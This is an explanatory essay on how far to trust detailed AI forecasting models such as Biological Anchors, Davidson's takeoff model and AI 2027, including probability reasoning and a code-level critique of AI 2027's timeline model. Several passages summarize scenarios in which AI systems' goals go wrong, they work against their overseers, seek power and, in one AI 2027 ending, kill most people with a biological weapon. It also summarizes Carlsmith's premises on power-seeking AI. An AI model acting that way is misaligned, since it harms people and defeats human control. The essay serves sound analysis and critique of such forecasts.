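# How far to trust detailed models of AI futures, and how their predictions have held up

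## What detailed models of AI futures are

A detailed model of AI futures is a scenario, simulation or structured argument that derives claims about future AI from several linked assumptions. These might concern how fast companies will increase their spending on computing, how much computing a given ability requires, or what happens once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Such models now shape what researchers, companies and governments expect from AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND.

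Two of the best-known models are Biological Anchors and AI 2027. Biological Anchors (2020), by Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates when someone could afford enough computation to train an AI system that transforms the world economy. Cotra based her estimate of how much computation this would take largely on biology. AI 2027 (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a story with specific dates in which AI systems start to drive AI research in 2027 and reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, by early 2028.

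It isn't obvious which of the two forecasts a careful reader should have trusted more, or for what, because each was partly right. Cotra assumed that AI would improve mainly through ever larger amounts of computation, and the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) judges in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that she was right. But her central date, in the early 2050s, looks about twenty years too late, chiefly because algorithms improved much faster than she assumed. AI 2027 got many details about 2025 right but depicted faster progress than occurred.

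### Three ways of producing a claim

Compute-based simulations forecast that an ability will arrive in the year when the available computation reaches the amount the ability requires. Nobody had trained a human-level AI, so Cotra based her estimates of the requirement, which she called anchors, on how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) intelligence had taken in nature. One anchor starts from the computation in a human brain. Another counts the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, which Alexander gives as about 10⁴⁵ FLOP; training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³. According to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and left 10% for the chance that all of them are much too low. To estimate when supply would meet the requirement, she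 projected how much companies would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy and how far better algorithms would reduce the requirement.

Cotra published all this as a draft of more than 200 pages. In the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she wrote that she had not yet settled many of the inputs and asked readers not to post the key charts on social media.

Tom Davidson extended the method in a later Open Philanthropy report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The report mainly estimates the length of "takeoff", the time from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can automate all of them. Davidson's simulation adds a feedback loop that Cotra's lacked, in which AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms as it automates more tasks, making more powerful AI affordable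 sooner. The median takeoff lasted about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. The median arrival date for AI that can do practically all cognitive work was 2043, compared with 2053 in Biological Anchors, even though Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required. The difference came from the feedback loop, larger assumed budgets, and the possibility of making up for weaker AI by running it with enormous amounts of computing power.

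A narrative scenario, such as AI 2027, follows one course of events. AI 2027 came from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In it, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and progress passes the human level around the middle of the year. The US government draws the AI companies closer, China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety as they race. By about 2029 AI has automated most of the economy, and if its goals have gone wrong, it could move against people as early as 2030.

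*AI 2027* came with research supplements, including a model for its dates. Equations can estimate when coding agents might start to speed up research, but the prediction that two governments would cut corners is a judgement about people. Even the dates need care, because 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, while his median had already slipped to 2028. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, as Alexander, a co-author, disclosed in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025).

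Chains of theoretical argument use few or no numbers. The classic case is the argument for rapid takeoff, which Sarma and colleagues trace to the statistician I. J. Good in 1966 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. If AI systems could do most AI research, they could build better AI systems, which would do the research better still, and years of progress might fit into months or weeks. All of this could happen inside a laboratory before outsiders saw any economic effect. The AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from a similar point but expects a more gradual takeoff. He argues that AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically, so the world will have changed visibly by the time of the dramatic speedup. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back however much of the research AI does. Each argument gives an order of events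 and a rough speed, but not a year.

In practice, the three kinds depend on each other. Davidson's simulation quantifies the feedback argument, and AI 2027 presents it as a story. If AI-driven research runs into hard limits, all three will be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

### Inputs, structure and two units

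An input is a quantity that the modeller supplies, such as the yearly growth factor for spending on computing. A value of 1.4 means that the budget rises 40% a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. A value of 1.6 multiplies it by about 110 over the same period. Small disagreements about an input can therefore lead to very different forecasts.

A model's structure is the set of equations or causal links that turns its inputs into predictions. In the simplest version of Davidson's takeoff model, time equals distance divided by speed. The distance is the growth in training computation between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, though he found anything from one to eight plausible. The speed, leaving out any help from AI, was about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives eight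 years. A reader who assumes one order of magnitude a year gets four years, having changed an input but not the structure.

Davidson then changed the model's structure. Modelling human investment more carefully, with its bottlenecks, raised the estimate from eight years to about twelve. Letting AI automate part of the research and of the wider economy cut it to about five. Running the simulation many times over the plausible range of inputs brought the median down to three. Someone who hears only "three years" can't tell how much of the estimate comes from evidence about AI and how much comes from choices about what to include in the model.

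Effective compute, the quantity that grows in this calculation, is the computation used to train a system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Alexander cites Epoch AI's figures for recent growth: computation grows about 3.6-fold a year and better algorithms make it about 3.0 times more efficient, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold (the factors are rounded). Measuring progress this way assumes that every improvement in method is equivalent to some amount of extra hardware. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Biological Anchors partly on this ground, because he expected a new kind of AI that no efficiency factor could represent. In Alexander's view, no such AI had appeared by early 2026.

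A time horizon measures ability instead of resources. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In December 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best systems doubled roughly every seven months, and Sarma and colleagues note signs that the doubling had sped up.

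To get a date from this trend, a modeller has to choose a threshold horizon. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI would need a horizon between a few weeks and a few months before it could seriously improve itself. If a month of work is 160 hours, getting there from five hours takes five doublings, which is 35 months at seven months each or 20 months at four. The choice of threshold matters about as much, because a horizon of four months instead of one adds two doublings.

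### What trust can mean

Trusting one of these models can mean believing the date it predicts, believing its account of how AI progress works, or being willing to prepare for what it describes. A person can do any one of these without the others.

To judge a forecast date, a reader needs to know which milestone it refers to. Cotra forecast AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, while Davidson's end point was the ability to automate every cognitive task. Even milestones that sound nearly alike can have forecast dates decades apart. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median year for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

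Believing a model's mechanism requires less precision than believing its dates, and the mechanism can be right even when a date is wrong. Alexander reports that when the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the forecast moved to about 2030. Alexander considers this good news for forecasting, because correcting one or two numbers was enough to produce an estimate that would have been valuable in 2020. A model that got the date right by luck couldn't be corrected this way. The 2030 estimate matches current opinion, but it hasn't yet been tested against events.

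Models can also be used to prepare. Sarma and colleagues compare forecasts of AI to the contingencies that defence planners work with. A planner prepares for a crisis over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be terrible, without first settling how likely it is. On this view, AI 2027 could be well worth a government's time even if most of its dates are wrong. Sarma and colleagues also give the best objection, which is that money and attention spent on a speculative future are unavailable for present problems, and a vivid enough catastrophe can justify almost any expense. Some preparations, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, are useful under nearly any forecast, but strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if powerful AI is close. So a planner doesn't need an exact year, but does need some view of the odds to decide on the expensive measures.

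### Why the main claims remain untested

It is too early to validate these models by comparing their forecasts with what happened, because AI has not yet transformed the economy on the scale that Cotra had in mind or automated all cognitive work. Sarma and colleagues describe the problem in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. No AGI forecasts have resolved yet, so nobody can calculate how often they come true, as one can for a weather service's forecasts.

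The verdict on Biological Anchors has the same weakness. Alexander calls Cotra's date twenty years late by comparing it with what informed people now expect, but those expectations, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, are also unresolved forecasts.

Past predictions give sceptics a decent argument. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, and found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', or from earlier predictions that had already failed. But most of the old predictions were informal and had vague targets, and detailed models are an attempt to improve on both points.

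Observers can still check a model's intermediate claims by asking whether spending grew as the modeller assumed, whether time horizons followed the projected trend, or whether an event that a scenario put in 2025 took place. These checks are useful, but they test some parts of a model better than others. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computation as a robust signal and specific AGI dates as a weak one. They also point out that Cotra assumed, but did not demonstrate, the step from brain-sized computation to human-level ability. Cotra's forecast date depends on that step, which spending data can't test.

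Outsiders can also test a model before the predicted events happen by rebuilding it, looking for coding errors and trying other assumptions. According to Sarma and colleagues, no one has done this systematically for Cotra's or Davidson's model. Critics have thoughtfully examined Cotra's assumptions, and Crox's exercise shows what Davidson's equations give with better data, though not whether the equations are right.

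A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* likened Cotra's framework to climate models because it works through causes instead of extending a trend line, and because anyone who disagrees can enter their own numbers. That is a strength, but a framework that can absorb almost any objection as a new input is also hard to prove wrong. Sarma and colleagues instead contrast AI forecasting with climate modeling. Large communities of scientists built and compared climate models over decades, whereas a single person or a small team usually produces a model of AI progress.

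Their review also calls for some caution. Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers report catching wrong and invented citations, but the review still seems to contain at least one error. It describes Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level AI to far superhuman AI, but Davidson measured the run-up to human level and wrote that the later stretch was not his focus. The researchers also say they did not search the literature systematically, so they could have missed a replication. Alexander's retrospective, which goes through the main critiques of Biological Anchors, doesn't mention one either.

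## What a scenario claims and how probable it can be

To check a scenario against events, someone must first turn its prose into claims that could prove false. This is hard because a good story mixes different kinds of claims. It may state an input, such as how much computation a company can afford, assert that one thing will cause another, predict an outcome and its date, or describe a mood. Each claim needs a resolution rule, written before the date arrives, that states what evidence would settle it and where that evidence will come from.

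### From story to claims

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a good text to practise on because its authors tried to be concrete. In late 2025 the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, is building data centres that will let it train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. In early 2026 it is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI assistants. By late 2026 the stock market has risen 30% in a year, and the job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil". Here is one possible rule for each claim.

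| Claim | Kind | Possible resolution rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP | Input | By 30 June 2026, Epoch AI estimates that some AI company has enough chips to perform 10²⁸ FLOP in a 150-day training run |
| AI assistants make its algorithmic progress 50% faster | Causal link | In a randomised trial in early 2026, researchers at a leading AI company finish projects at least 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it |
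| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | Dated outcome | The S&P 500 ends 2026 between 25% and 35% above its level at the end of 2025 |
| The junior job market is in turmoil | Qualitative description | US advertisements for junior software jobs in late 2026 are at least 25% below their level a year earlier |

Even the input takes some interpretation. The story gives no date for the data centres' completion, so whoever writes the rule has to pick one. The story also describes what OpenBrain could train, but the next model OpenBrain does train, Agent-1, uses only 4×10²⁷ FLOP. The 150 days come from a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland. The text gives 10²⁸ FLOP as a thousand times GPT-4's computation, but its figure for GPT-4, 2×10²⁵, makes the ratio 500, so a rule should use the number of FLOP instead of the comparison.

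The claim that AI speeds up the company's research is the hardest to settle, because nobody can observe the same company in the same months without its AI. AI 2027 defines the speedup carefully. With AI, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without it, including the time experiments take to run. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, so overall progress speeds up by only about 25%. A trial that times individual projects would be an imperfect stand-in for this, since faster projects don't necessarily add up to faster progress.

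The headline number for the stock market is easy to check, but the scenario also has OpenBrain, Nvidia and the companies that have best integrated AI leading the rise. If analysts identify the best integrators by whose shares went up, the claim about those companies can't fail. The prediction of "turmoil" can't fail either until someone chooses a number to define it. A reader who scores the 25% fall in job advertisements as a miss has refuted their own interpretation of the word, which may or may not be the intended one.

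OpenBrain also has to be matched to a real company. The scenario puts its rivals three to nine months behind, so an assessor who picks the company afterwards can shift a result by months. The benchmark scores in the footnotes make better claims than the descriptions around them. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025 and 80% in early 2026. One footnote puts a typical skilled non-expert at 70%, while another treats 80% as that person's level. If an agent scored 75%, the claim that it is "as good as a skilled non-expert" could therefore be judged true or false.

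Some details aren't meant as predictions. The scenario has the US Defense Department hire OpenBrain through a particular type of contract, but the authors explain in a footnote that they chose that type for concreteness and weren't confident it was the most likely. The broader claim is that the department greatly expands its direct contracting with the leading AI company.

### The most likely year and the median year

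Readers can use rules like these to judge whether a claim is true, but they also need to know how likely the authors thought it was. The year in the title of *AI 2027* is the one its authors considered most likely, and it was earlier than their median estimates. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to the page to prevent misunderstandings about this.

The most likely year and the median year can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster gives only a 25% chance of AGI by the end of that year. The median, the year when the total passes 50%, is 2029. Forecasts of AI often have this lopsided shape because a breakthrough can't come earlier than today but could come decades from now.

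Co-author Eli Lifland explained the gap in *50* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He said the date was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median then moved later, but shifting the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a 20% chance that events would move at least that quickly.

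During 2027, AI in the story goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. Unlike the start date, this pace is roughly the authors' median guess. They think it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so the same progress might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

A scenario that takes the likeliest course at every step would be less eventful than the real world usually is. Lifland gives the example of some wild event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest course will never include it, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises for this reason, though he adds that each one included would have given critics something specific to call absurd.

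### What each added detail costs

Every event a scenario requires can only lower the probability of the whole. If a story needs ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty steps it is about 1%.

But the steps in a scenario are rarely independent. Say there is a 75% chance that AI research is fairly easy to speed up, in which case each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of happening. If it is hard, each step has a 35% chance. Any single step still has an 80% chance overall, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But the chance of all ten is now 0.75 × 0.95¹⁰ plus a negligible amount from the hard case, or about 45%, four times the earlier answer.

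The difference arises because each step that happens is evidence for the easy case. Once the first step has happened, the chance of the second rises from 80% to 88%, and by the tenth step the chance is about 95%. If the steps were so closely connected that either all ten happened or none did, the whole story would have an 80% chance.

Many of the events in *AI 2027* make later ones more likely. Better coding agents speed up research, and the resulting systems are worth stealing and alarming enough to draw in the government. Multiplying separate guesses for each event will therefore underestimate the probability of the whole story. Some events can also make others less likely, as when earlier government involvement tightens security and makes theft harder. A reader needs the conditional probability of each event, meaning the chance that it happens given that everything before it in the story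 has happened.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

People tend to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because it requires the suspension to happen. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both.

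Students made the same error. Half of a group of 245 undergraduates in British Columbia estimated the chance that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Their estimates averaged 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their estimates averaged 3.1%.

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves, and one who hadn't thought of Poland might reasonably have raised the estimate on being reminded of it. But some people still judge the more detailed statement more likely when they compare both. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated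 man, errors fell to 29%, so the causal connection between age and heart attacks explained much of the error.

Scenarios consist largely of such connections. In another of the experiments, students ranked how likely a police investigation of a businessman was to find various things. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% thought this more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did. Adding a motive makes a murder easier to believe, even though it rules out murders with other motives. *AI 2027* likewise explains that China steals OpenBrain's model because it is falling behind. The explanation makes the theft more convincing, but it also narrows the claim.

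The essay *Burdensome Details* advises readers to be alarmed by every "and" in a prediction and, in the diplomatic case, to cut the probability by at least a factor of four. The alarm is sensible, but no single discount can be right for every added detail. If an invasion of Poland were practically the only thing that could end relations, mentioning it should barely lower the probability. If it were one of ten equally likely causes, mentioning it should lower the probability by a factor of ten.

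Imagining many scenarios instead of one doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence, though scenario consultants recommend it for that purpose. According to the economics site Econlib's 2006 summary of his book, the political scientist Philip Tetlock had a panel of political experts work through detailed futures for Canada, including several ways it could break up, and for the Japanese economy. Beforehand, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Each future had become more believable as the experts filled it in, but they hadn't lowered their probabilities for the others to compensate. The effect was strongest among specialists with an open-minded, eclectic style, whom Tetlock calls foxes and who were otherwise his better forecasters. Experts committed to one big theory dismissed the odd possibilities and were less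 affected.

Econlib also reports that the exercise made the experts less accurate, because they raised the odds of things that didn't happen. That finding would be weak on its own, since we saw only one outcome and Canada might have broken up. But the 158% total would have been a mistake whether or not Canada broke up.

A later experiment suggests that the harm is avoidable. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, including Tetlock, randomly assigned volunteer forecasters to different kinds of training. One 45-minute module, on scenarios, taught them to generate alternative futures and draw decision trees, and warned them against letting the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to more than one. Forecasters who took it did better than those with no training. Those who took a module on probability, which taught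 them to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, did better still. Among people working alone, the average error score in the first week of a question (0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible) was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

Those gains are modest, and the questions stayed open for only about three months on average. The experiment also can't separate the effect of imagining futures from the effect of the warning about totals. Still, the warning is easy to follow. A reader impressed by the theft in *AI 2027* can list the alternatives, including a failed attempt and no attempt, and assign probabilities to all the outcomes so that they add up to 100%.

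### When splitting makes the answer too low

A sceptic can also misuse the multiplication of probabilities. The main example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on an idea of Yudkowsky's, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which makes 0.5⁶, or about 2%, overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's numbers he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

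Trump's win doesn't by itself show that 2% was too low, because unlikely things happen. The gap in March is stronger evidence. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than he looked in August, and Silver doesn't seem to have allowed for this in his probabilities for the later stages. Arbital notes that, before it happens, it is hard to imagine being that surprised. It also points out that some stages may be optional. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

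People are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities. If an outcome really has a 90% chance and someone divides it into ten necessary steps, each step needs a conditional probability of about 99%. Most people would feel reckless writing 99% ten times. If they write 90% instead, the result is 35%, and a sceptic can lower it further by listing more steps.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is a correct rule, and the errors come from the numbers and the choice of steps, so Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should reason this way. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a defence of the scenario's forecasting model, argues more generally that people have to make decisions anyway, so it is useful to share imperfect probabilities along with the reasons for them.

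The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power against human wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act on their own: 65%.
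2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Making them safe in this respect is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control: 40%.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The running product falls from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changing only the two 40% premises to 60% is enough to raise the product to almost 12%.

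Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so he avoids the mistake of treating the premises as independent. He could still have failed to imagine vividly enough what a world that satisfied the first four premises would be like. Final estimates from reviewers of the report ranged from far below 1% to above 75%, with Kokotajlo at 65%. The six premises help show where two people disagree, but they evidently don't make them agree. A sensible check is to estimate the final outcome directly as well. If the direct estimate is 30% and the product is 5%, at least one of the two is wrong, and going back through the steps may show which.

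### Which futures count as the same story

When critics say that detailed scenarios are too specific to be probable, scenario writers have a good reply, which is that any real future will be full of details nobody would have bet on. Lifland largely agreed with this when asked about it on AXRP. He said the team tried to choose the most likely option on the main points, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AIs' goals go wrong, and then had to fill in specifics it knew were unlikely. For instance, the AIs in the story come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal, an outcome to which Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. On this view, the probability that matters is that of the whole family of similar futures. If ten mutually exclusive stories each have a 2% chance of happening, there is a 20% chance that one of them will.

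This works when a detail can change without affecting the conclusion. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs kill most people with a biological weapon in 2030. A reader who finds that implausible can delete it and lose very little, because by then the AIs control the economy and the governments defer to them. Lifland calls the outcome overdetermined at that point, and the argument depends on how the AIs gained that power.

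The theft of OpenBrain's model is different because it takes China from well behind to only a few months behind. This is why OpenBrain's overseers feel pressure to keep racing when they find signs that their AI is working against them. Without the theft they would have more time, and might well choose differently. The family can include futures in which Chinese companies catch up by their own efforts, but someone has to estimate separately how likely that is.

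A family of scenarios can also leave out futures that are hard to write down. Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which the slowdown lasted long enough to be robust, had trouble making any version realistic, and learned something from the failure. That may be so, but Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability by scenarios favours outcomes with one clear chain of likely steps over outcomes that could happen in many ways, each unlikely. A long slowdown might be of the second kind, in which case the difficulty of writing the story would be poor evidence that it won't happen.

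The reply is testable only if the author defines the family at publication, before seeing what happens. A family that includes every future in which AI becomes powerful at some point is very probable, because it rules out almost nothing. A narrower family could be every future in which, by the end of 2028, AI outperforms people at every cognitive task and the leading American company is less than a year ahead of China. This definition doesn't require the contracts, the theft or the biological weapon, and the author can give it a probability that readers can later check against what happened.

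## Checking a model before its predictions come due

Readers can find faults in a forecasting model before its predictions come due. If the modeller has published the code, anyone can ask whether the code matches the write-up, whether the model reproduces the recent past, which inputs most affect the result, and whether another plausible curve would fit the same data. titotal, a computational physicist writing under a pen name, asked all four questions about the model published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). The modellers paid a $500 bounty for the errors titotal found, and in December they answered the critique at length in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

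### The model and its curve

The model forecasts when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extends METR's trend in time horizons, at an 80% success rate, until it reaches the task length that the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder must handle. Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Eli Lifland chose ten years. The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortens the time to account for AI's help with research. It repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges the forecasters set.

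The trend starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In nearly half of the runs, each further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even without AI helping with research. The authors called this growth "superexponential", which only means faster than exponential, but gave no equation, so titotal derived one from their description.

Call the starting horizon H₀, the first doubling time T₀ and the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks α. The first doubling takes T₀, the next T₀(1 − α), the one after that T₀(1 − α)², and so on. Adding up this series gives the time needed for n doublings:

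t = T₀ [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α). After n doublings the horizon is H₀ × 2ⁿ, so

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when α is 0.1), so the horizon rises towards infinity as the bracket shrinks to zero, which happens at t = T₀/α. With the model's numbers that is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, around the start of 2029. For later dates the equation gives meaningless results. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

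Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is about 250 working hours, and ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 256 hours. An exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time reaches the threshold in 45 months. The superexponential curve reaches it in 45 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 29 months. AI's help with research then shortens both times.

### Does the code match the write-up?

A reader can check a model by taking each quantity that the write-up presents as calculated and looking for the line of code that uses it. This was manageable for the April model, which had only about 300 lines, and it revealed a large gap in the authors' preferred version.

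That version starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of research-engineering tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best human score, extends the time-horizon trend from there, and adds several delays for abilities the test doesn't cover. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which put the date between early 2026 and early 2027. But the code didn't use the curve. Each forecaster had entered an interval by hand: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

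titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word on learning that a table in the write-up did list the forecasters' own dates. The authors replied that the curve had informed those dates without determining them, and they reworded the text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, sees nothing wrong with using a calculation as the starting point for a guess, though he agrees that they should have made this clear. It matters to anyone following the forecast, because a date calculated from test scores will move when new scores come in, while a date entered by hand moves only when the forecaster has a change of mind.

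The best-known graph from the project had worse problems. It showed past time horizons and a curve rising steeply to March 2027, when the scenario's superhuman coder arrives. The curve did not come from the model. Lifland told titotal that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. According to the graph's caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph placed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons the authors considered too short to mean much. Scott Alexander also posted a version that labelled 50% horizons as 80% horizons, and corrected it after titotal pointed out the mistake. Months later the authors found that a coding error had given the curve a shape they hadn't intended.

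These errors mattered because Alexander and Kokotajlo had pointed to new AI systems landing near the curve as support for their forecast, although Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell. The authors have apologised for the graph. They also argue that it understated their case, because the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path to March 2027, so the new results would have looked even better compared with the real model. They are probably right about the direction of the error, but nobody had made that comparison at the time.

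### Running the model backwards

A hindcast tests whether a model can reproduce what is already known. One way is to start the simulation at a past date and run it to the present. Instead, titotal ran the model's equations backwards from 2025 to see what they implied about AI's contribution to research in earlier years.

The model multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by a factor that grows as AI improves. Lifland's central guesses were 1.1 at the start, since AI tools were already helping a little, and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists. Between those points, the code raised the factor by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, so at the halfway point it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. The code then averaged the factor with 1, because in this model AI assistance doesn't speed up the supply of computing power.

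The rule isn't specific to 2025, so it should give sensible answers for 2022 as well. With Jurkovic's inputs, the overall factor for 2022 was around 0.6. The factor is meant to compare the speed of research with AI to research without it, so this would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. titotal calculated that the rule also implied progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated in the write-up that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. titotal found that for the rule to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the factor for a superhuman coder would have to be only 1.17.

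The problem came from a bug. Lifland had meant the constant percentage growth to apply only to the factor's gain above 1, which would rise from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway, the gain is √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, so the factor is 1.87 instead of 3.06. Going back in time, the gain shrinks towards zero, so the factor never falls below 1. The bug had made past research too slow and future research too fast, so a test on 2022 exposed an error in the forecast for 2027. Correcting it alone moved the median date nine months later.

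Peter Johnson, another critic who received a bounty, found further problems. After the authors addressed his and titotal's criticisms and made a few small improvements of their own, the simpler version's median date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's inputs, moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The forecasters then ran their own hindcast of the corrected rule. Before looking at the result, they collected six people's estimates of how much earlier AI systems had sped up research, and the rule matched these reasonably well. But the six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three research fellows at the project, and there were no direct measurements to compare with. The match therefore shows only that the corrected rule fits what people close to the project believe about the past, which is a fairly weak test.

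Hindcasting time horizons is a harder test because METR has measured them. In titotal's plot, the superexponential version fitted the past badly and the exponential version fitted it only loosely. Correcting the bug made the superexponential version fit well, which the authors attribute largely to luck, since they had never tested the fit before publication. The correction made the exponential version fit the early points worse, as expected, because its 4.5-month doubling time is shorter than the long-run seven months.

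The authors think hindcasts are useful but shouldn't constrain a forecast too tightly. METR's record has few data points and combines three sets of tasks, and they doubt that an 80% horizon of two seconds makes sense for GPT-3. Mowshowitz adds that the superexponential curves describe something everyone expects in the future, so there is little reason to require them to match the past. AI's help might be nearly worthless until agents can work unsupervised, then quickly become valuable. But a model defended this way needs to include that threshold. The April model didn't, and Mowshowitz concedes that this part needed reworking.

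### Finding the inputs that matter

The simplest sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time across its plausible range and records how much the result changes. The table does this for the superexponential curve, leaving out any help from AI in research. The range for the first doubling time is the authors' 80% interval, and the thresholds are Jurkovic's and Lifland's. The other two ranges are illustrative.

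| Input changed | Range | Months to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 29 |
| First doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 16 to 59 |
| Shrinkage of each doubling time (α) | 0 to 20% | 45 to 20 |
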